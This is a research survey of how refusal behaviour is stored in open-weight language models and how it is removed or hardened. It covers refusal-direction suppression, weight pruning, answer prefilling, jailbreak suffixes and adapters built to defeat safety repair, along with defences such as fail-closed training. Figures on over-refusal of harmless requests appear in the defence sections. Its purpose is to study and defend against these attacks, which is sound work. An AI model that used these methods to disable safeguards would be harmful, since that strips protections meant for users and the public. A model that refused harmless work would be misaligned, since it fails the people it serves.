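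Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained every weight of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to refuse harmful requests. In most layers the resulting change had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so it was spread over dozens of directions. Yet a LoRA adapter of rank 1 made the model about as safe and kept its mathematics, science and programming scores close to the original's. Adapting one of the three matrices in each MLP block worked as well or better, and restricting the adapter to 16 of the 48 layers gave nearly as good results. The safety tests used plain harmful questions and did not include jailbreaks.

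Full training therefore changes a model much more than refusal requires. A rank-1 change is enough to add refusals, but this does not show that refusals a developer built in through full training depend on a single direction in the weights, since the measured changes had a far higher rank. Stable rank makes no difference to subtraction, because a user with both files can undo a change spread over 100 directions as exactly as a change in one. Whether low-rank safety is easier to train away is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

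Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified linear model to find out when LoRA preserves what a model already knows. If the adapter's rank exceeds what the safety task needs by Δ, the error it causes on the original task is at most roughly:

C × Δ / (stable rank of the original task)

C is the error of a model that has learned nothing about that task. With an excess of 7, an original task of stable rank 100 suffers at most 7% of C, while one of stable rank 10 may suffer 70%. But the proof assumes non-interference, meaning that the two tasks use input directions at right angles to each other, and it doesn't explain why a real model should have this property.

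The formula implies that LoRA should do worse when the ability to be preserved is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found such a case in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, where LoRA balanced safety and usefulness poorly. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning. Mou and colleagues' results cast doubt on this explanation, because LoRA worked well on three chat models that weren't reasoning models either. But those models were about five times larger and the tests of usefulness were different, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

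### Refusal added along one direction

A developer can also make a rank-one change without any training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen the refusal direction by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the refusal direction, w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows, and α sets the strength. An input x now produces the old output Wx plus α(w̄ᵀx)s, which for a typical input is a small push towards refusal.

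On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 14.8% to 1.8%, while MMLU went from 68.0% to 67.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Mou and colleagues measured 40.05% for the same Qwen model before any patch, so the two papers' figures can't be used to judge which method is better. The side effects were larger in very small models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters went from following 98.6% of harmless instructions to following 91.4%.

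Abu Shairah and colleagues present their method as the reverse of a known kind of training-free tampering, which suppresses the same direction, s. The added safety is unusually vulnerable to this tampering because the whole added term lies along s. A user who fully suppresses s also cancels the addition, and doesn't need the original weights to do so. This follows from the equation, but the paper does not test it.

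The method also restored refusals in "uncensored" models, which other developers had fine-tuned to comply with everything. One with eight billion parameters had refused 65.8% of plain harmful requests and now refused all of them. But one family of jailbreak prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%, so the paper's description of the model as fully re-aligned goes too far.

### The same arithmetic as repair

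Businesses often fine-tune chat models, and this can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Several groups have used the safety delta to restore refusals. Hsu and colleagues calculate the difference in weights between a model's public chat and base versions. In each layer, they compare the business's LoRA update with the part of it that lies along this difference. Where the two are too dissimilar, they keep only that part.

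In one test, training on 100 harmful examples raised attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3.03% to 95.76%, and the repair brought it back to 3.03%. That training had taught the model nothing useful, so a second test is more informative. In it, Hsu and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. The repair reduced attack success from 45.45% to 8.79%, and the quality score for summaries fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest a larger loss of usefulness, but the loss may have been small here because the repair altered only about 11% of the adapted layers.

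*LSSF* (2026) describes a more selective version, which adds only the low-rank part of a safety delta back to the customised model. Both methods rely on a correction computed once for a given model. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one correction can serve adapters from different fields. They trained pairs of adapters for eight professional fields, one with safety data and one without, and measured the change that made each adapter safe. Between fields, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, which means they pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe is of little use for a legal one.

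Arazzi and colleagues instead trained a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs corrected weights. It blends two translators, because the more aggressive one made all adapters nearly identical and erased much of their expertise. Across seven backbones, the network reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13%. It kept 88% of the adapters' knowledge, by a measure based on the similarity of answers before and after repair. Safe LoRA left attack success at 53.7% in this comparison, but the conditions were harder than in its original tests because these backbones were pre-trained models with no refusals of their own.

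The network did less well on 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public site. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two of the adapters became slightly worse. Some of the 14 came from publishers who had removed refusals on purpose, so the repair can work even when the publisher is not well-meaning, provided the publisher has not designed the adapter to defeat it. When Arazzi and colleagues designed an adapter to do so, the repaired model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% when they repaired the same adapter without such interference. The person who downloads the adapter must also choose to run the repair, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

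## Measurements of where ordinary safety training ends up

Most open-weight chat models have no separate safety component, because their developers trained refusals into the same weights as everything else. Even if that training changed weights throughout, refusals may depend on one small part of the network. Someone who finds that part can disable it, much as they would leave out an adapter.

Researchers look for safety components by suppressing some of a model's weights, neurons or directions and checking whether refusals stop while other abilities remain. This is called localisation.

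### Weights that matter for refusals and little else

In an early study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat for weights specific to safety. Picking the weights that matter most for refusals also picks ones needed for general language ability, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. When they removed those weights from the 7B model, its average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, slightly below the 0.38 or so expected from guessing.

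Wei and colleagues scored every weight for its importance to refusals and, separately, for its importance to ordinary answers. They called a weight safety-critical if it ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They separated ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix, in a similar way, keeping only what lay at right angles to the components needed for ordinary answers.

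Removing less than 3% of the weights raised attack success to nearly 100%, with accuracy still above 0.50. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 of 4,096) also broke the safeguard. In one such case, attack success rose to 71% in ordinary use and above 90% under two kinds of attack, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

The result for ranks is more convincing. Guessing would score 0.38, so a drop from 0.58 to 0.50 removes nearly two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so incoherent answers from a damaged model could raise the success rate.

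They also found that part of a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without being essential to refusing the harmful ones. In the smaller model, more than half of the attention heads carried enough information to tell the two apart with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate of these heads weakened refusals less than removing the safety-critical weights did, for the same loss of model accuracy.

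Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights protects refusals during later training, as it should if refusals are stored only in those weights. They fine-tuned the smaller model on harmless instructions, which can weaken refusals as a side effect. With 10 training examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights, chosen by their importance to safety, reduced attack success from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced attack success only from 94% to 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old ones.

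*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) builds on their method to narrow down which weights a hardware fault would have to hit to weaken a model's refusals.

### One direction in the activations

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied activations instead of weights in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found a direction in the residual stream along which activations for harmful and harmless requests differ on average.

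Such a difference could be a by-product of refusing rather than its cause, so the researchers tested what happened when they changed it. Suppressing activity along this refusal direction led the models to answer many harmful requests that they had refused before, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

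This training-free tampering requires no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. On a standard set of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate on Qwen 72B from 8.5% to 78.0%. On Llama-2 70B, the rate reached 4.4% with the developer's standing safety instructions in place and 62.9% without them. The 62.9% figure is the relevant one for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the instructions out.

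The models kept most of their general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, MMLU scores fell by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which models often refuse to discuss, so the direction probably affects more than plain refusals.

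Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks act on the same refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested one jailbreak suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply, by adding it to harmful requests put to one small Qwen model. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length had little effect. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

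The finding also holds in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and confirmed that both interventions had the expected effect.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction may stand for something like harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026) cites later work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. When some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing, its activations may still mark the request as harmful. Suppressing refusals therefore does not necessarily remove the model's ability to recognise harm.

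### Several directions with a shared core

The word "single" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper has not held up well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone consists of every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basis directions:

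r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

Each Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model tested had cones spanned by up to five basis directions, and suppressing a direction sampled from a cone could disable refusals. Adding dimensions made the effect less reliable, though it stayed more reliable in larger Qwen models.

The basis directions are at right angles to one another, but suppressing one can still affect another. The second direction's expression is unchanged at the point of suppression, but later layers compute with the altered activations, and their non-linear steps can change it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this and set a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if suppressing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer.

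Several directions approximately passed this test and still affected refusals, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, suppressing more of them together raised attack success further, and suppressing four or more worked better than suppressing the original single direction. This suggests that partly separate mechanisms contribute to refusal. But the search used target answers generated with the help of the original direction, which may have limited how different the new directions could be.

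More refusal directions do not automatically make a model safer. Safety is distributed only if any one mechanism is enough for a refusal, so that an attacker has to disable them all. When a refusal requires every mechanism to work, each additional one gives an attacker another way to prevent it. The cones look more like this latter case, because suppressing one well-chosen direction often disabled refusals. The gains from combining independent directions suggest a limited amount of distributed safety.

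In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to reconcile findings that refusal depends on one direction with findings that it depends on many. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, incomplete questions and things a model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct. Adding activity along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, each one raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts above 90%. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with one direction producing legal warnings and another producing short expressions of confusion.

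Suppressing directions gave different results. In Gemma-2-9B, suppressing a direction drawn from a single kind of refusal reversed between 0% and 14.1% of refusals in a mixed test, while suppressing one drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%. In the other two models, suppressing the combined direction reversed 69.5% and 87.1%. The paper's text describes a stronger effect for the safety direction than these figures suggest, so the result for the combined direction is more reliable.

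Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations with a small number of active features. They found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to particular topics or styles. The 11 directions are thus different combinations of features, many of which they share.

### No large region reserved for safety

Ponkshe and colleagues, whose experiments on safety deltas cast doubt on simple linear filters, also looked for a region of activations that serves safety alone. They recorded activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. They then compared the main directions of each set:

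overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the two sets of directions) / (size of the smaller set)

In some cases, a set of harmful prompts overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set, which would not be expected if harmful prompts had a region of their own. Similarly, the weight changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those that had made the model safe.

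This result can be consistent with the refusal direction because the two measurements differ in resolution. In an invented example, two sets of prompts each have ten main directions. They share nine, and the tenth in each set is at right angles to all of the other set's. The overlap is 0.9, yet the tenth direction separates the sets perfectly. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested in their weight experiments contained 1% of the possible directions, or about 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide. Their results are good evidence against a large region reserved for safety, but their tests could miss a single narrow direction.

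Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether a safety region stays the same when researchers use different harmful requests to find it. They applied four published methods, including Wei and colleagues', to ten datasets. For each method, they divided the number of weights or neurons found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one. A ratio of 1 would mean all ten datasets identified the same region.

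| What the method selects | Agreement across ten datasets | After removing parts important to ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, ranked by effect on the model's loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, ranked by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights of a LoRA adapter | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They also examined a fourth method, which selects whole layers, but could not reproduce its results. (The first two rows are variants of a single method.) Removing the parts that also matter for ordinary answers lowered the agreement between searches in every case, so much of what the searches had in common was not specific to safety.

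The scores make the regions look less stable than they are, because a weight counts as shared only if all ten searches find it. If ten searches each find 100 weights, of which 70 are the same every time and 30 are unique to that search, the score is 70 / (70 + 300) = 0.19, even though most of each region is stable. Random selections of 5% of the weights would score almost zero. The scores are therefore compatible with a common core, but its boundary depends on the requests used to find it. For the two weight-ranking variants, datasets with more similar meanings produced more similar regions.

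Other methods give more stable results. *NeST* (2026) found overlaps of 90.5% and 87.6% between repeated searches for safety neurons in Llama models, and reports that most of these neurons stayed the same when the harmful prompts came from another source. However, high overlap is easier to reach between two searches than across ten. *NeST* also picks neurons by how well they reveal that a prompt is harmful, not by how much refusals depend on them. The results for attention heads in Llama-2 showed that these two measures can differ.

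*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes another positive result, in which Chen and colleagues restored 90% of safety behaviour by intervening on about 5% of neurons. Many of these neurons also contributed to helpfulness, with different patterns of activation. This overlap would explain why searches find regions that affect safety but none that affect only safety.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of refusals

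Counting refusals can make a change of wording look like a loss of safety. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ranked the 350,208 feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-4B by how much they influence whether an answer opens with refusing or complying words, then suppressed the top 50.

Suppressing 50 neurons reduced the model's preference for refusing words by 64% on the prompts used to find the neurons and by 57% on 200 others. Suppressing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 520 harmful requests, 80% of the responses changed form, but only three complied harmfully, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Suppressing 500 neurons did not remove these warnings. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control a thin layer of wording over more robust behaviour, which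 they attribute to pre-training.

A smaller test in the same paper fits this conclusion less well. Suppressing the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test classified answers of at most 60 tokens as either refusal or compliance, so it may have counted warnings as compliance. The larger test is better evidence about harmful content, but it covers only one small model.

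Suppressing 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusing words by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect on it in Gemma-2-9B. Joad and colleagues, however, reversed 81.1% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals by suppressing one direction. A model may therefore have a weak point that a search through neurons does not find.

The parts that refusals depend on may also differ from the parts that training changed. Liu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. All the weight changes above their detection threshold were in the attention blocks, and none involved the 50 feed-forward neurons their method had identified. They infer that training taught the attention blocks to send a signal through existing neurons. A safety delta records where the weights changed, so it may not show where the resulting behaviour is easiest to interrupt.

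### Many contributors and one bottleneck

Most of these findings are consistent with each other if many components contribute to refusals by adding to the same direction in the residual stream, which components in different layers can do. In an invented example, 40 components each add 0.25 to the refusal direction when a request is harmful, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 6.

| Intervention | Total along the refusal direction | Result |
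|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Refuses |
| Remove any 10 components | 7.5 | Refuses |
| Remove any 20 components | 5 | Complies |
| Suppress the direction | 0 | Complies |
| Keep all 40, but train other parts to add −5 | 5 | Complies |

Two searches could succeed with different sets of 20 components, which matches the unstable regions that Li and colleagues measured. The last row shows how fine-tuning could overcome frozen weights, as it did in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The refusal is spread widely through the weights, even though one cut in the activations disables it.

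Real networks only partly follow this arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested whether the effects of suppressing the neurons they studied add up. In Qwen3-4B, the effect of suppressing 50 neurons was within 4% of the predicted sum. In Llama-3.2-3B, it exceeded the prediction by 11% to 37%, depending on how many neurons they suppressed. There are also several refusal directions, some of them nearly independent, so the bottleneck is wider than one number.

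A successful cut shows only that interrupting a part of the model is enough to stop refusals on the tested requests, not that the part stores the behaviour, that training changed that part, or that no other cut would work. The same doubt applies outside safety. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* notes that researchers once proposed particular neurons as the location of facts, and that later work questioned whether intervening on those neurons shows where knowledge is stored.

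Refusing a request and writing a harmful answer seem to rely on partly different weights, so locating refusals does not locate everything that makes a model safe or dangerous. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified a small set of weights that models use to produce many kinds of harmful answers. Removing these weights sharply reduced harmful content, even when the model could not refuse. The altered models largely kept their general ability but refused harmless questions about finance more often.

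Someone tampering with a downloaded model needs only a change that stops it refusing, wherever the refusal behaviour is stored. Ordinary refusal training can therefore be nearly as easy to disable as an attached module, but the result is less predictable. Leaving out an adapter restores a known backbone exactly, whereas suppressing the refusal direction produces a new model that may still refuse some requests, as Qwen 72B did. Some researchers have tried to train models that keep refusing after such changes.

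## Experiments that spread refusal through the network

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, no matter how few parts of the network produce the refusal. A model with only one way to refuse can therefore do as well in training as one with several independent ways. To give models backup ways to refuse, several groups have changed the training so that the model must refuse without the parts it usually relies on.

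### Learning to refuse with parts disabled

The methods differ in detail but share the same basic steps:

1. Find the neurons or directions that the model's refusals currently depend on.
2. Disable them temporarily while the model processes harmful training requests.
3. Adjust the weights until the model refuses anyway.
4. Train on harmless requests at the same time, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
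5. Remove the temporary intervention. Some methods first search the changed model again and repeat the process.

The third step works because training cannot improve refusals through a disabled part of the network. A disabled neuron, for example, outputs zero whatever its weights are, so training has to strengthen other parts instead. The finished model runs with every neuron and direction active.

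### Fail-closed alignment

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) disable directions in the residual stream. In safety engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, while a fail-open system grants access. Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary refusal training produces fail-open models, because suppressing one direction is often enough to end refusals.

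The training runs for ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that the current model's refusals depend on, then disables it along with all the directions found in earlier rounds. Suppose activations had only three numbers and a harmful request produced (3, 4, 2). If refusals depend on the first number, the first round sets it to zero and trains the model with (0, 4, 2). If refusals then come to depend on the second number, the next round sets both to zero and trains the model with (0, 0, 2).

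In each round, training minimises the sum of two losses:

total loss = L_refuse(known directions disabled) + λ L_keep(nothing disabled)

L_refuse falls as refusals of harmful requests become more probable. L_keep grows as the model's answers to harmless requests move away from those of the original model, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless test requests that Gemma-2-2B answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. The main experiments used λ = 1.

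Coalson and Hong trained five models and tested each with six kinds of jailbreak. Three of the jailbreaks adapt to the model they target, and the researchers ran these again for each trained model. The table shows the average attack success and the share of 50 suspicious-looking but harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
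|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Across the five models, average attack success fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The main drawback is over-refusal. After training, the models answered 79.6% of harmless requests that look suspicious, down from 92.4%. They answered 97.5% of ordinary requests, and Coalson and Hong average the two results into an overall compliance rate of 88.5%. Over-refusal may be somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because the training data included 200 other requests from the same suspicious-looking set. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability hardly changed, falling from 63.4% to 62.9%.

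The average also obscures differences between jailbreaks. One still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, where no other exceeded 3%.

### Testing the directions themselves

Against jailbreaks, fail-closed training is not clearly better than latent adversarial training, an existing method that disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. Attack success averaged 2.1% with latent adversarial training, and the difference of 0.44 percentage points between the methods was not statistically significant. The two methods differ much more under tampering that requires no training. When Coalson and Hong suppressed a refusal direction in four of the models, attack success averaged 2.5% after fail-closed training, 22.4% after latent adversarial training, and 75.4% without either.

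A method that trains on disturbed inputs, and never removes a direction, also produced such resistance, averaging 5.5% in the same test. But its models answered only 46% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, so some of their resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse.

To check whether the ten rounds had created redundancy, Coalson and Hong suppressed all ten training directions at once in Llama-3-8B. Attack success rose from 0% to 1%. They also trained a comparison model in which each round disabled only the newest direction. Suppressing its ten directions together raised attack success to 97%. The comparison model had learned several directions that could each cause a refusal, but no other mechanism produced refusals when all of them were suppressed. Disabling one direction at a time therefore does not guarantee redundancy. Two earlier methods, ReFAT and DeepRefusal, also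 suppress a single direction during training, and abliteration-resistant tuning targets suppression of the refusal direction.

Ten rounds can yield fewer than ten working directions. In Llama-3-8B, adding activity along five of the directions noticeably increased refusals of harmless requests, and three of those five made the model refuse more than 90% of such requests. Harmful requests produced almost no activity along the last five directions. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through non-linear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot find.

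Suppressing a single direction found by optimisation raised attack success on the hardened Llama-3-8B to 17.0%, far more than suppressing all ten training directions did, which suggests that a weak direction remained. An attacker can use directions that the defender did not train against. Coalson and Hong suppressed these other directions only one at a time, so a repeated search might raise attack success further.

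A person who runs the model can also attack it without changing the weights, by dictating the opening words of its answer. Fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% on three of the five models, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B, the model that did best against jailbreaks.

### Redundancy across neurons

Other groups disable individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They test the result by pruning, an attack that permanently sets the output of selected neurons to zero. In a milder approach, SafeNeuron (Wang et al., February 2026) identifies the neurons most closely associated with safety, freezes their weights and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, so that other neurons learn to refuse too.

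A frozen neuron still works during training, however, so the model can keep refusing through it, and there is little pressure on the other neurons to take over. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled the neurons instead and left all weights trainable. They compared their results with SafeNeuron's published figures on ten models. After pruning, the SafeNeuron models answered between 20 and 270 of 313 harmful requests, and the Mask2Shield models between 1 and 44. The pruning attack searched each trained model afresh, so the defence did not depend on the attacker choosing the same neurons as the defender.

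Ying and colleagues also pruned increasing shares of the neurons in one small Llama model. Attack success stayed below 6% at every level, and once they had removed 10% of the neurons, an automated judge rated every output invalid. The model stopped producing usable text before it started to comply, which is what defenders want from tamper resistance. The method made some models less capable. Gemma-7B's accuracy on school mathematics, for instance, fell from 33.2% to 26.5%.

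Disabling a fixed set of neurons could move refusals to another small set. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this with a method they call distributed safety alignment. They first estimate how much each neuron supports refusals and disable the top 8,000 throughout training. They also use dropout to switch off a random 15% of the remaining activations at every step.

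Dropout favours many small contributions over a few large ones. If neuron j adds c_j to the refusal signal, dropping each neuron with probability p and scaling up the survivors makes the signal vary by:

variance = p/(1 − p) × Σ c_j²

If the signal has a total strength of 10 and p = 0.15, its variance is 17.6 when one neuron supplies all of it, but only 0.18 when 100 neurons supply 0.1 each. The single neuron's signal disappears in 15% of training steps, which raises the training loss each time.

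Xie and colleagues compared their method with SafeNeuron and with ordinary preference training on safe and unsafe answers. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests two models answered after the strongest pruning attack, which removed about 3,700 neurons, and after suppression of the refusal direction.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, pruned | Qwen2.5-7B, direction suppressed | Llama-3.2-3B, pruned | Llama-3.2-3B, direction suppressed |
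|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 279 | 299 | 176 | 133 |
| Preference training | 245 | 295 | 22 | 55 |
| SafeNeuron | 183 | 295 | 20 | 113 |
| Masking and dropout | 9 | 289 | 7 | 17 |

The pruned Qwen model still answered all the harmless test requests and kept its accuracy on school mathematics, so damage to the model does not explain its refusals. Over-refusal rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%. When Xie and colleagues repeatedly searched for and removed the most important refusal neurons, they had to remove 8,004 to weaken refusals as much as removing 183 did in the original model. In a separate test, 39 of 313 attacks succeeded after three rounds that removed 10,191 neurons in total.

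Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with only masking or only dropout, and another that simply imitated safe answers. After pruning, these versions answered between 21 and 38 requests, so plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data accounts for most of the drop from 279, and disabling neurons accounts for the rest.

The number of neurons disabled in training also matters. When training disabled 1,000 neurons instead of 8,000, the pruned Qwen model answered none of the 313 harmful requests, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless ones. A different pruning attack still succeeded on 168 harmful requests.

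### When many neurons share one direction

Suppressing the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 289 of 313 requests after training, only ten fewer than before. A model can therefore withstand the removal of thousands of neurons and still fail when someone suppresses one direction. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same attack succeeded on only 17 requests.

One possible explanation is that the new refusal neurons in Qwen2.5-7B all write to the same direction as the old ones, though Xie and colleagues do not propose this. For example, a hypothetical model might have 1,000 refusal neurons that each add 0.01 to a single direction, and refuse if the total exceeds 2. A second model might split its 1,000 neurons equally between two directions and refuse if the total along either exceeds 2.

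| Change | All neurons on one direction | Neurons divided between two directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10: refuses | 5 and 5: refuses |
| Remove half the neurons on each direction | 5: refuses | 2.5 and 2.5: refuses |
| Suppress one direction | 0: complies | 0 and 5: refuses |
| Suppress both directions | – | 0 and 0: complies |

Both models have redundancy across neurons, but only the model with two directions also has redundancy across directions. Pruning half the neurons cannot reveal this difference. Similarly, training that disables neurons does not force a model to use a second direction, because the remaining neurons can restore the refusal by writing more strongly to the direction it already uses.

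This does not explain why Llama-3.2-3B did so much better. Suppressing the direction was already less effective on the original Llama, succeeding on 133 requests, compared with 299 on the original Qwen. Llama's refusals may have depended less on one direction from the start, and training could have reduced that dependence further. Two models are too few to tell which result is typical.

SafeNeuron's results are another reason to treat the two forms of redundancy separately. On Llama-3.2-3B, it did about as well against pruning as ordinary preference training, with 20 requests answered compared with 22. It did much worse against direction suppression, with 113 requests answered compared with 55 for ordinary preference training.

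Spreading refusal across several directions, by contrast, also seems to spread it somewhat across neurons. Coalson and Hong pruned neurons from four of their fail-closed models, which they had trained only to withstand the loss of directions. In three of the four original models, pruning raised attack success to at least 85% while accuracy fell by less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success first passed 85%. They identified refusals by their opening words, so they may have counted some incoherent answers as compliance in both the original and the fail-closed models.

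### Searching again as refusals move

Training changes the weights, so refusals may come to depend on different neurons from those identified at the start. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the search for these neurons every 200 training steps. At each layer, it trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests, then disables the 5% of neurons that contribute most to recognising the harmful ones. Training rewards refusals both with and without those neurons, and penalises differences between the model's outputs in the two conditions.

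Gao and colleagues designed the method for developers fine-tuning a model for their own task. In their main test, the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows attack success after neuron pruning.

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

When Gao and colleagues replaced the repeated search with SafeNeuron's single search, attack success on the Llama model rose from 4% to 29%. Searching every 800 steps instead of every 200 raised it to 26%. When attackers knew how the method worked, five rounds of searching and pruning succeeded 9% of the time on the Llama model, compared with 83% without a defence.

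The contribution of disabling neurons to this resistance is less clear. Refusal training alone left attack success at 71%. Also disabling neurons, but without the penalty for different outputs, gave 78%, which is no improvement. The low figure appeared only when all the components were used, so the penalty seems to be as important as the disabling.

Accuracy on film reviews fell by one to three percentage points. The largest loss on any of the four tasks was seven points, when Qwen2.5-7B fell from 65% to 58% on school mathematics. Gao and colleagues did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. They also did not test suppressing the refusal direction, so their results don't show whether NeuronGuard's extra neurons share a bottleneck.

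Gao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method lowers an upper bound on attack success. They suppose that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α and needs only one success:

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s

With 100 neurons and α = 0.05, P is 99%. If the defence makes 80 of them unavailable to the attacker, P falls to 64%. But the defence disables those neurons only during training, and they work normally in the released model, so the attacker can still target them. The proof also assumes that an attack needs only one neuron, whereas with redundancy one would not be enough. The pruning experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

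### Redundant refusals in a small adapter

Refusals can be spread through the network without changing every weight. Coalson and Hong repeated their training on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B using LoRA adapters with about 5% as many parameters as the model. Attack success and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the full-training results. Compliance with harmless requests improved from 95.2% to 97.2% on Llama and from 86.1% to 94.4% on Gemma. The Qwen2.5-14B results in the earlier table come from LoRA training alone.

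A LoRA update of rank r can add activity along up to r directions in the output of each matrix it modifies, so the rank of 128 that Coalson and Hong used leaves ample room for ten refusal directions. The rank-one change that Abu Shairah and colleagues made modifies matrices throughout the network, but it adds activity along the same single direction in all of them.

How a developer delivers safety (which weights change and whether a user can undo the change) is therefore separate from how the model represents it (what its refusals depend on when it runs). A modestly sized adapter can produce refusals that survive the removal of ten directions, while refusals from full refusal training can disappear when just one is removed.

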